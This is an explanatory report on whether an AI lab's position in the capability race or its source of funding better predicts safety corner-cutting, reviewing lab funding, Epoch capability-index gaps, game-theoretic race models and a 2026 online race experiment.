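# Does falling behind in the AI race, or the source of a lab's money, drive safety corner-cutting?

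## What does the claim say, and what does it compete with?

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and each largely decides for itself how long to test a new model before releasing it. One hypothesis, which has serious competitors, is that a company's place in the race is a better predictor of how much safety risk it takes than the source of its money. On this view, a lab that has fallen behind and still wants to win will cut corners whether its money comes from venture capital or from the profits of an advertising business.

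The most obvious rival explanation is that a lab's source of money drives corner-cutting. An independent company has to impress investors before its cash runs out, so one might expect it to hurry more than a division of a rich conglomerate, which can wait. Yet both kinds of company have been accused of cutting corners in the past few years. In April 2023 Google employees told Bloomberg that their company was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up with ChatGPT. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta staff feared the rush to popularise the company's chatbots had crossed ethical lines. That month, people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that safety checks that once took months were now given days. In July 2025 researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for releasing its model Grok 4 without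 a safety report.

Both conglomerates (Google and Meta) and labs that began as independents (OpenAI and xAI) have been accused of cutting corners on safety. If funding source alone drove corner-cutting, the complaints should be concentrated in one group. Accusations are easy to make, though, and xAI's accusers worked for its competitors.

### Terms

Race position means how far a lab is ahead of or behind its best rival in capability when it makes a decision. The leader is the lab with the most capable model at that time. A laggard is behind the leader but still trying to win, which excludes companies that have given up on the frontier. A fast follower aims only to reproduce the leader's capabilities soon after they appear. The gap is the distance between leader and laggard, measured in months or in points on an index.

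Funding source means where a lab's money comes from: outside investors and customers, a parent company's other businesses, or a wealthy owner.

Corner-cutting means skipping, shortening or overriding a safety step that the lab had promised, planned or previously taken. This definition compares a lab with its own record, so it can be applied to companies with very different policies. But a lab that never promised anything and never tested much has few steps to skip, so it can look better than a lab that promised a great deal and did most of it.

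People often use "rushing" for three kinds of misconduct, only one of which directly concerns safety. The Financial Times report on OpenAI concerned reduced testing. If the report is right, the company had less chance of finding a dangerous capability before the public got the model. The complaint about Grok 4 concerned reduced disclosure. xAI released it without a system card (Google's term is model card), the document in which a developer normally reports its safety tests. A missing card is a reason for suspicion, but a lab can test thoroughly and publish nothing, or publish promptly after little testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November 2026, the day the models came out, which is no evidence either way about how long the testers had.

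Dishonest benchmark claims have even less to do with safety. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a high place on a popular public leaderboard, but it had earned that place with a version tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. This misled developers who were choosing a model, but it did not make the model more dangerous. Inflated scores still matter to the claim because outsiders use benchmark scores to measure race position, and a trailing lab that inflates its scores looks closer to the leader than it is.

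### Who pays for the labs

The funding categories were fairly distinct in 2023 but had blurred by December 2026, mainly because of two stock-market listings. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in early 2026 and listed in June. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) calls it a "rocket-and-AI company" and says the listing raised $85.7 billion. Anthropic listed on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion in what *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) describes as the largest initial offering in history.

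OpenAI is still private. It filed for a listing in June 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI, company behind ChatGPT, files for IPO*, 2026), but it plans to list in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI seeks to accelerate fundraising ahead of Anthropic IPO, sources say*. Meanwhile, it has again sought money from private investors. CoinGape's *OpenAI Secures $15B Funding at $1.25T Valuation Amid Anthropic IPO Buzz* cites a CNBC report of a $15 billion round shortly before Anthropic's IPO.

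| Developer | Origin | Main source of money | Ownership and listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nonprofit, 2015 | Outside investors and customers | Private; filed to list in June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Independent company, 2021 | Outside investors and customers | On Nasdaq since November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Start-up that Google bought in 2014 | Alphabet's other businesses, chiefly advertising | Division of a listed company |
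| Meta | In-house research group | Advertising on Meta's own platforms | Listed; Mark Zuckerberg controls the votes |
| xAI | Musk's start-up, 2023 | Outside investors and Musk, then SpaceX | Part of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Offshoot of a Chinese hedge fund, 2023 | The hedge fund High-Flyer | Private |
| Mistral | French start-up, 2023 | Outside investors and customers | Private; the chip-equipment maker ASML took a large stake in 2025 |

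A single label describes little of how a lab like Anthropic is funded and controlled. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes through one special share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, so holders of ordinary shares cannot outvote either. Amazon and Google each own a stake worth more than $100 billion. Google's parent therefore funds one frontier lab and owns part of a competitor. Anyone who argues that funding drives safety has to specify which feature of funding they mean, such as who can run out of money, who can fire the chief executive, or who collects the profit.

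xAI has passed through nearly every category in three years, from a wealthy founder's start-up with outside backers to a unit of a listed company. That makes it a useful case, since most labs have changed their position in the race far more often than their paymaster.

### How to tell who is ahead

The usual measure of race position is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks used in the index. Simple averaging would not work because no model has taken all of them, and old benchmarks become useless once every new model scores near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, instead uses a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams.

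The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast the score rises with capability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should solve about 25% of the puzzles, and a model at 150 about 72%. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the table of results, without using information about who made a model or when. It then rescales the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

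Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a one-point gap equals a little under a month of progress. Applying that rate to Epoch AI's published scores for four early 2026 releases gives the following gaps in time.

| Model | Release | ECI | Best rival at that date | Gap in points | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 19 February | 155.1 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 155.9 | 0.8 | under 1 |
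| Muse Spark (Meta) | 8 April | 154.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.9 | 3.3 | about 3 |
| Grok 4.3 Beta (xAI) | 17 April | 148.9 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.9 | 9.0 | about 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 April | 149.7 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.3 | 11.6 | about 10 |

These figures are less precise than they look. DeepSeek's model came out one day after GPT-5.5 Pro, and would have been seven months behind instead of ten if it had come out two days earlier. The scores also have wide 90% intervals. Muse Spark's runs from 151.1 to 162.4, and GPT-5.4 Pro's central estimate falls well inside that range. The top of Grok 4.3's interval is just below the bottom of GPT-5.4 Pro's. The index can separate labs that are far behind from labs that are close, but it can't reliably rank labs a point or two apart.

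The source of the scores also matters. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report flattering results and tune their models for particular benchmarks. It runs its own tests and collects independent ones, which helps with selective reporting but does less to address tuning.

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* dates the end of that lead to February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. From then through June 2026, the leader changed 17 times, and the median model led for about seven weeks. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

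The seventeen changes count each time a new model took the lead, and in many of them one OpenAI model replaced another. The leading company changed less often. After o1-mini took the lead in September 2024, OpenAI held it for most of the next year and a half. Google took the lead with Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025 and lost it to OpenAI's o3 sixteen days later. Google took the lead again with Gemini 3 Pro that November and held it for about three weeks.

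Anthropic may have taken the lead in June 2026, when ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160. Epoch re-estimates every score when new results arrive, and its later table shows GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points.

By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stood at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, though Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164 on software benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which uses a competing index, put Claude Fable 5.2 first in mid-November and GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon behind both. So OpenAI and Anthropic were the front-runners at the end of 2026, and which of them led depended largely on the choice of subject and index.

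### Four explanations

According to the laggard hypothesis, the lab that is behind takes the most risk, because a gamble gives it some chance of first place while careful work would leave it a respectable second. The Google employees who spoke to Bloomberg made this argument about their own company. In 1987, James March and Zur Shapira argued more generally in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* that managers accept more risk when they are missing their targets than when the targets look secure. If the hypothesis is right, a lab should become more careless as it falls further behind and more careful as it catches up, even if its owner stays the same.

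In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom instead attributed the danger to a project's fear that another will overtake it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a developer can use a comfortable lead to work on safety but has no time to spare when the lead is thin. This thin-lead hypothesis predicts that OpenAI was most careful during GPT-4's roughly year-long lead, and that leading developers have cut more corners since then because their rivals have been only weeks behind.

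If a laggard closes most of its gap with the leader, the laggard hypothesis predicts that it will cut fewer corners on safety, while the thin-lead hypothesis predicts that the leader will cut more. Both could happen at once, and then catching up would move the risk from one company to another without obviously reducing it.

AI labs have long used versions of the funding hypothesis to describe themselves. OpenAI's founders announced in 2015 that freedom from financial obligations would let them concentrate on benefiting humanity, which implies that labs with such obligations would do worse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different version when the company listed. In remarks reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he said that the company's stronger finances strengthened its resolve to do the right thing. The first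 version treats investors as a threat to good conduct and the second treats their money as a protection, but both predict that a lab's conduct will change when its funding changes and otherwise stay the same. If either is right, xAI's merger and Anthropic's listing should affect how the two labs test their models, and Google should have behaved much the same in 2023 as in 2026.

The bleakest of the four explanations is that competition pushes every lab alike to cut corners on safety. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, quit Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* quotes him as saying that they were "gambling with our lives". NDTV extends the argument to the whole industry. It cites a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei of 16 models from ten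 leading Chinese companies that September, and compares this with its own rough figure of 10 to 12 from the big American labs. If this explanation is right, safety practice should slip everywhere at about the same time, and neither how far behind a lab is nor who owns it should explain much of the difference between labs.

Both pieces of evidence are limited. Coxon has seen two labs from the inside, and most commentators have seen none, but both labs were independent and near the front, so his testimony cannot separate shared pressure from the effects of a thin lead or of outside investors. A count of releases shows that companies are busy, but not how well they tested what they released.

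The hypotheses are also hard to distinguish because race position and funding source overlap. The two labs in front at the end of 2026 had relied on outside investors as they grew, while Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, all well behind OpenAI in that spring's scores, were funded by a parent company or a wealthy owner. A finding that those three are less careful would fit the laggard hypothesis and the funding hypothesis equally well. Google is more informative because it went from chasing ChatGPT to briefly leading the index with the same parent company funding it throughout.

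## What do models of AI races predict for leaders and laggards?

Researchers have been writing mathematical models of AI races since at least 2013. To build one, an author must state what a lab gains and loses by skipping a safety step, and how much it knows about its rivals. A model can't show what Google or OpenAI actually did. One small model produces two seemingly competing hypotheses, the laggard and the thin-lead, depending on what the teams know.

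### Capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

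A team with capability 0.8 that chooses safety 0.5 therefore scores 0.3. It loses to a team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.4 and then has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. When e is 0, the team does not care which team succeeds, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity can apply to companies as well as hostile states, since it can include anything a lab loses when a rival succeeds first, such as customers and investors.

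Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. Suppose first that each team knows its own capability but nobody else's. Taking slightly less care makes a team slightly more likely to win, and winning is worth se more to it than watching an equally careful rival win. But in the cases where it would have won anyway, it has made its own AI more dangerous for nothing. For a team with capability x, the gain and the loss balance when

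s · e · (n − 1) = x · (1 − s′)

where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. A straight line through zero solves this:

s(x) = x / (en − e + 1)

A team whose capability exceeds the denominator chooses total safety. With two teams and enmity at 1, safety is half of capability, so a team with capability 0.2 chooses safety of 0.1 and a team with 0.8 chooses 0.4. This is a simple version of the laggard hypothesis, in which the weak team takes fewer precautions because it has little chance of winning if it is careful, while the strong team can give up part of its advantage for safety. With five teams instead of two, the strong team's safety drops from 0.4 to 0.16.

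The weak team still loses, by 0.1 to 0.4. In this equilibrium the most capable team always wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster, so a laggard's carelessness causes harm only if every team is weak. Adding rivals can reduce the danger when capability matters a lot, because a larger field is less likely to contain only weak teams.

Now suppose that everyone can see everyone's capability. Call the leader's advantage Δ and its safety s. To overtake the leader, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. If it does that and wins, its AI works with probability s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the second team gets (1 − e)s on average. The second team is indifferent when

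s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives s = Δ/e

The leader's safety depends entirely on its lead and on how much its rival minds losing (e). If the leader took more care than these allow, the second team would cut safety to overtake it, and if it took less, it would run a needless risk. A lead of e or more allows total safety. This result is the thin-lead hypothesis, derived from the same scoring rule and payoffs.

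Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalise the model and also derive the second team's level of safety, which is (1 − e)Δ/e as long as the lead is smaller than e. Putting numbers into the two formulas gives the following.

| Lead | Leader's safety, e = 0.5 | Laggard's safety, e = 0.5 | Leader's safety, e = 1 | Laggard's safety, e = 1 |
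|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

In every row, the laggard is more reckless than the leader, as the laggard hypothesis predicts. But with moderate enmity, the laggard becomes more reckless as it catches up, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. If labs behaved this way, both Google and OpenAI would have grown less careful as Google caught up.

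Real labs fall somewhere between private and public knowledge of capability, because anyone can compare released models but a lab can only guess at what its rivals are still training. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that disaster is least likely when teams don't know even their own capability. When capability ranges from 0 to 1, two teams with enmity at 1 face a 67% chance of disaster whether each knows only its own capability or both teams'. With no knowledge, each would choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance would be 50%. When capability ranges from 0 to 2, so that it matters more relative to skimping on safety, the chance is 33% with private knowledge, 42% with public knowledge and zero with none.

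The better score wins every time in this model, which is a strong thing to assume about research. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck in. If one team's score exceeds the other's by d, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m · d))

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With d at 0.5, the better team wins 62% of the time when m is 1 and over 99% of the time when m is 10. A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because each precaution that a team drops buys it a larger improvement in its odds. Luck also gives the laggard a real chance of winning, so its own safety level starts to matter.

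Luck also affects whether information makes a race safer. Rivals who know each other's positions may feel less pressure if they find they are far apart, or slash their precautions if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless decisiveness (m) is high. In the case they plot, public knowledge is more dangerous only when m exceeds 6.

Their historical examples include the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The United States had behaved like a laggard while it was ahead, which suggests that a test of the laggard hypothesis should measure where a lab thought it stood. But the example was chosen to illustrate a model, and the speed of the buildup doesn't show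 that it was careless.

### When a laggard gambles and when it gives up

The teams in these models make one choice and then learn who has won. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead models a race over many periods, so a player can wait until it understands the technology better. The players are meant to be rival states, but the model applies equally well to two labs.

Each player's knowledge stands at level 1, 2 or 3 and has some chance of rising every period. A player can wait or deploy a version of the technology at any level up to its own. Deploying the most powerful version it can build carries the "full implementation risk" of a disaster. Deploying a version one level lower carries a smaller "partial implementation risk", because the player understands the older version better. There is no risk of disaster at level 3. The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's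 is −e, and a disaster lowers each player's payoff by 1.

If the leader is at level 2 and the laggard is at level 1, anything the laggard deploys is at the limit of its knowledge, so the laggard always runs the full risk. The leader can deploy something equally capable at the partial risk. A laggard that catches up to level 2 can therefore get the same performance as before with less danger.

A laggard may have reason not to wait. Suppose that its attempt has an 11% chance of disaster and a 3% chance of winning, while the leader's more careful attempt has a 1% chance of disaster and a 13% chance of winning. Otherwise, an attempt fails and the race continues. Suppose also that the laggard is unlikely to learn much more before the race ends. The laggard's payoff is 0 if it wins, −1 if there is a disaster and −e if the leader wins. Its average payoff is therefore −11/14, or −0.79, if its own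 attempt ends the race, and −(1 + 13e)/14 if the leader's attempt does. The second figure is −0.91 when e is 0.9 and −0.54 when e is 0.5, so the laggard does better to make its own attempt in the first case and to wait in the second.

So the laggard with high enmity still competes, although its attempt is almost four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win, while the laggard with moderate enmity drops out.

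Stafford and colleagues prove a general version of this. The outcome depends on enmity multiplied by "low-tech performance", the chance that an attempt with level 1 technology ends the race (0.14 in the example). This product falls into one of three regions.

| Enmity × low-tech performance | What the players do | What happens to the danger if the laggard catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Above a threshold τ | The laggard deploys at full risk | It falls |
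| Between twice the partial risk and τ | The laggard waits; both deploy cautiously once they are level | It rises |
| At or below twice the partial risk | Both wait until the technology is safe | It stays at zero |

The proof requires low partial risk, moderate full risk, and knowledge that advances either slowly enough or quickly enough. Where the game has several equilibria, the table compares the safest ones, so it describes rivals who avoid needless risk.

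In the model, players that are level are careful, a player somewhat behind takes risks, and one whose technology is too far behind to win gives up, however much it hates losing. Recklessness therefore rises and then falls as the gap widens, so a researcher who fitted a straight line could find no relation between the two, even if the model were right.

The laggard's risk-taking can also make the leader less careful. A disaster hurts both players, so a leader that expects its rival to try something dangerous may cut corners to win first. The laggard would then be the cause of the leader's corner-cutting, but an observer who looked only at the leader would probably blame its thin lead.

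In this model, safety research can increase the total danger, because people do more of a dangerous activity when it becomes safer. Economists call this risk compensation. In one low-enmity case that Stafford and colleagues compute, the laggard can stay out of the race as long as a full-risk attempt would cause a disaster more than about 17% of the time. If safety research lowers that figure to 16%, both players deploy the most powerful version they have, and the total danger rises. Further improvement then reduces the danger, because neither player is still holding back. With high enmity, players are more likely to be deploying at full risk already, so safety research is more likely to help.

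### Why the player behind prefers high variance

Economists studied risk-taking by laggards before they considered AI labs. *R&D Competition when Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader of an endless research race picks a safe technology and the laggard picks a risky one.

Suppose a lab is 3 points behind with one release left, and the leader's next model will add 2 points. With a dependable method, the lab would also add 2 points and finish 3 points behind. A riskier method would add 6 points one time in three and otherwise nothing. It also adds 2 points on average, but the lab would win a third of the time, so the lab prefers it. The leader prefers the dependable method because it is already ahead, and a gamble can only put its lead at risk.

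Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for Broke or Play It Safe*, study this kind of choice, in which players control the variance of their progress but not its average. Patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. Anderson and Cabral also give a condition under which both players take risks when neither has much of a lead. Both sides in a close race could then be reckless, much as the thin-lead hypothesis suggests.

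A high-variance strategy doesn't have to reduce safety, though, since a lab can bet on an unproven design and then test the result for six months. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) describes a laggard that gambles without skipping any safety step. It deliberately takes a less promising research path, because following the leader's path would only keep it behind.

Skipping a test also differs from a long shot because it gets the product out sooner on average, which helps a leader as well as a laggard. The variance argument singles out laggards only when cutting a corner brings a small chance of winning the race and a larger chance of ruin. Cutting a corner just to release a product three weeks early does not obviously fit that description.

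Laggards also quit in older work on patent races. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a firm with a tiny head start can drive its rival out of the race if the rival has no way to leapfrog it. AI labs can leapfrog one another, as the changes of leader on the Epoch index show, and that may be why so few have quit.

### Racing and pacing

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for labs to slow down so that safety work could catch up. That month Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* under what conditions two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

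Each firm in the model chooses its speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed g, slower than full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk per unit of time stays constant or grows as the firm moves further above the threshold.

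Fudenberg and Koh focus on two patterns of behaviour, racing and pacing. In racing, both firms always develop at full speed. In pacing, the laggard always races, while the leader runs to a chosen distance above the threshold and then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level and the threshold has reached them, they advance together at speed g. If safety is too far behind, the leader races forever instead of pausing.

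The pacing pattern of a hurrying laggard and a patient leader is weaker support for the laggard hypothesis than it looks. The laggard's hurry is harmless in this model because only the most capable system can cause the disaster. That assumption fits the fear of losing control over the most advanced AI better than it fits misuse, since an attacker can use a weaker model if its developer left off the safeguards. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the laggard is dangerous because it can cause the disaster itself. Under either assumption, fast releases from a trailing lab are poor evidence of danger until someone has examined what the lab released.

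Whether firms race or pace themselves depends on how much profit growth they lose by slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. A firm that slows alone from full speed to speed g loses (1 − g)α in profit growth. If its rival slows too, it regains (1 − g)β, so the net loss is (1 − g)(α − β). Fudenberg and Koh compare these losses with the "effective hazard", the constant risk of disaster that would make endless racing exactly as unattractive as the actual risk does.

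With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the two costs are 1 and 0.5. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium but permanent joint pacing from the threshold is not. If it is above 1, pacing is an equilibrium but racing is not. Between 0.5 and 1, both are equilibria.

In that middle range, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a leader slightly ahead. If the rival will race regardless, the leader gets 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing until the rival catches up. If the rival would pace after catching up, the leader does better by slowing. The leader's position is the same in both cases and only its expectation about the rival differs, so race position alone cannot predict conduct under these conditions.

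Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Firms can keep up with a rising threshold at no risk, so they give up less by holding back as safety advances. In the 2022 model, where players decide only once whether a dangerous system has become safe enough to use, the same progress could backfire through risk compensation.

Fudenberg and Koh then relax the assumption that each firm can see what the other is doing by supposing that a new model stays hidden inside the firm for a fixed lag before release. A firm that has agreed to pace can secretly run at full speed for that long, and by the time its rival notices, it has a lead it can keep. With a six-month lag and g at one half, the lead equals three months of full-speed development. The only deterrent is that the rival will race from then on. Pacing survives any lag when the risk is high, only a short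 enough lag when the risk is in the middle range, and not even a brief one when the risk is low. Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, information about rivals makes the race safer, the opposite of what Armstrong found in 2013. Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot respond to what they learn, so knowing that a rival is close only pushes them to take more risk. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can punish a rival that cheats, but only after they detect the cheating. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators within the labs, which would shorten the delay before cheating is detected.

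But better monitoring doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can't restart once they stop. If news of a rival's stop travels slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. But when each firm only moderately trusts the other to act sensibly, somewhat faster news can also do harm, because each is then tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

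### More firms, and the advantage of going second

If competition pushes every lab to cut corners, the number of labs should matter more than which labs are ahead. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide a limited stock of resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely.

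Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. Her co-author Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms in this position have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, because a rule that binds all of them relieves the pressure to race.

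In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much racing shortens the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit. If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less of the benefit. Gan took the 18 months, along with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, from another group's scenario, so the figures are illustrations of a mechanism rather than forecasts.

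Releasing second can also have advantages. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that can each release a system now or keep testing it privately for another period. The first to release wins a larger share of the market, but its release also shows everyone whether its system is safe. If the two systems are alike, the rival learns about the safety of its own system without having to test it.

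When an unsafe system is fairly unlikely, firms may release too early. As the likelihood rises, they may instead hold back and let their rival take the risk, until it is high enough that neither firm should release and neither does. Firms with similar technology are more likely to rush, because a firm whose own system is safe expects its rival's to be safe too and wants to claim the market first.

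A lab that trails by several months can watch what happens to the leader's users before it ships anything comparable. None of the race models above includes this reason for a laggard to be patient. After watching, the lab may decide that some of its own tests are unnecessary. If it had promised those tests, skipping them counts as corner-cutting, even though the lab has learned much of what they would have shown. The leader's experience is a weak substitute for testing where the two systems differ, or where the leader's safeguards prevented the harm and the laggard has none.

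### Who bears the risk, how many prizes, and whose money

In most of these models, a disaster harms everyone equally. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) instead model a race in which the setback falls on the developer who ignored safety. They simulate a population of developers who copy whatever strategy has been working well. If ignoring safety makes a developer one and a half times as fast, then in a short race the group does better with everyone safe once the risk of a setback passes 33%. But developers settle on safe behaviour only when the risk passes 78%. Between 33% and 78%, they ignore safety and the group is worse off, even though each developer bears the risk of its own choice.

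Han and colleagues report that those results still hold when everyone shares the risk, so corner-cutting does not depend on the threat of a shared disaster. That threat does give the leader an added motive to win before a reckless rival causes the disaster. A lab that feared only lawsuits and damage to its own reputation would not have this motive.

Han and colleagues also drop the assumption of a single prize. Their developers earn something at every step as well as a large reward at the end. When the end is distant, the regular earnings outweigh the final reward and safe strategies spread, provided that setbacks are likely enough or that someone catches enough of the developers who cut corners. Recent AI competition looks more like a series of small prizes than one big one, since few models stay at the top of the Epoch index for long. A laggard that misses one release can try again with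 the next, so it has less reason to take large risks. The single-prize models would better describe a lab whose leaders believe that one coming system will decide the race permanently.

Almost none of the models includes the source of a lab's money. In Gan's model, labs divide their computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, but their payoff doesn't include revenue from customers. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues comes closest. In it, giving every firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe changes sign at the critical market size. With few firms, extra resources can leave room for safety as well as speed, so rich parent companies might lower the risk in a small industry and raise it in a crowded one. This result depends on how much money firms have, though, and would be the same whether the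 money came from advertising or venture capital.

The 2013 model could represent a threat to a lab's survival as higher enmity, e. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same e, but a start-up that would go bankrupt if it lost has more at stake than a division whose parent would keep funding it. Suppose the leader has an advantage of 0.3. If the laggard is the division, with e at 0.5, the leader chooses safety of 0.6 and the laggard chooses 0.3. If the laggard is the start-up, with e at 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the laggard's to zero. The leader's own finances don't affect this result, because its safety depends on how tempted the laggard is to undercut it. A study that compared labs only by their own funding would therefore miss the effect of the laggard's finances on the leader's safety.

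The risk of running out of cash could also affect safety by making a lab less patient. A lab with a one-in-five chance of failing within a year has less reason to care about profits after that. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, impatience makes pacing harder to sustain whenever the danger grows with distance above the threshold. But both firms in the model are equally patient, so it does not cover a rich conglomerate racing a start-up that is short of money. In Stafford and colleagues' model, staying in the race costs nothing. If each period cost money, a laggard with a shrinking budget might deploy a dangerous system just to stop spending.

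In Gan's model, a lab that had to serve enough customers to pay its bills would have less computing power for capability research. That alone could slow the lab down, so a tight budget does not have to make it reckless. However, the lab might also do less safety research.

In the model by Choi and colleagues, a firm pays for part of the harm it causes, and a larger share makes an early release less tempting. They assume that firms can always pay. A start-up with little money could not, so the threat of damages would deter it less than it would deter a conglomerate with other businesses whose assets a court could reach, whichever of them was ahead.

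## Do people take more risk when they fall behind in a contest?

The players in race models work out their best move and make it, but real people may panic, copy each other or misjudge the odds, so we also need to look at how they behave in actual contests. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and asked each to play a company racing a rival for technological supremacy. Han also led the 2019 simulation in which developers ignored safety even though they bore the risk themselves.

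### The 2026 race experiment

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player 1 step forward and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more than Safe, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player with more steps won 100 units (£2), and tied players split the prize.

A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40% chance of losing everything. Tied players faced the same kind of risk, but losers faced none.

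Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe. Both predictions failed. Players in the two groups chose Unsafe equally often, about 56% of the time, and appetite for risk predicted nothing. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. (One caption in the preprint reverses this last comparison, but the averages and the test statistics agree.)

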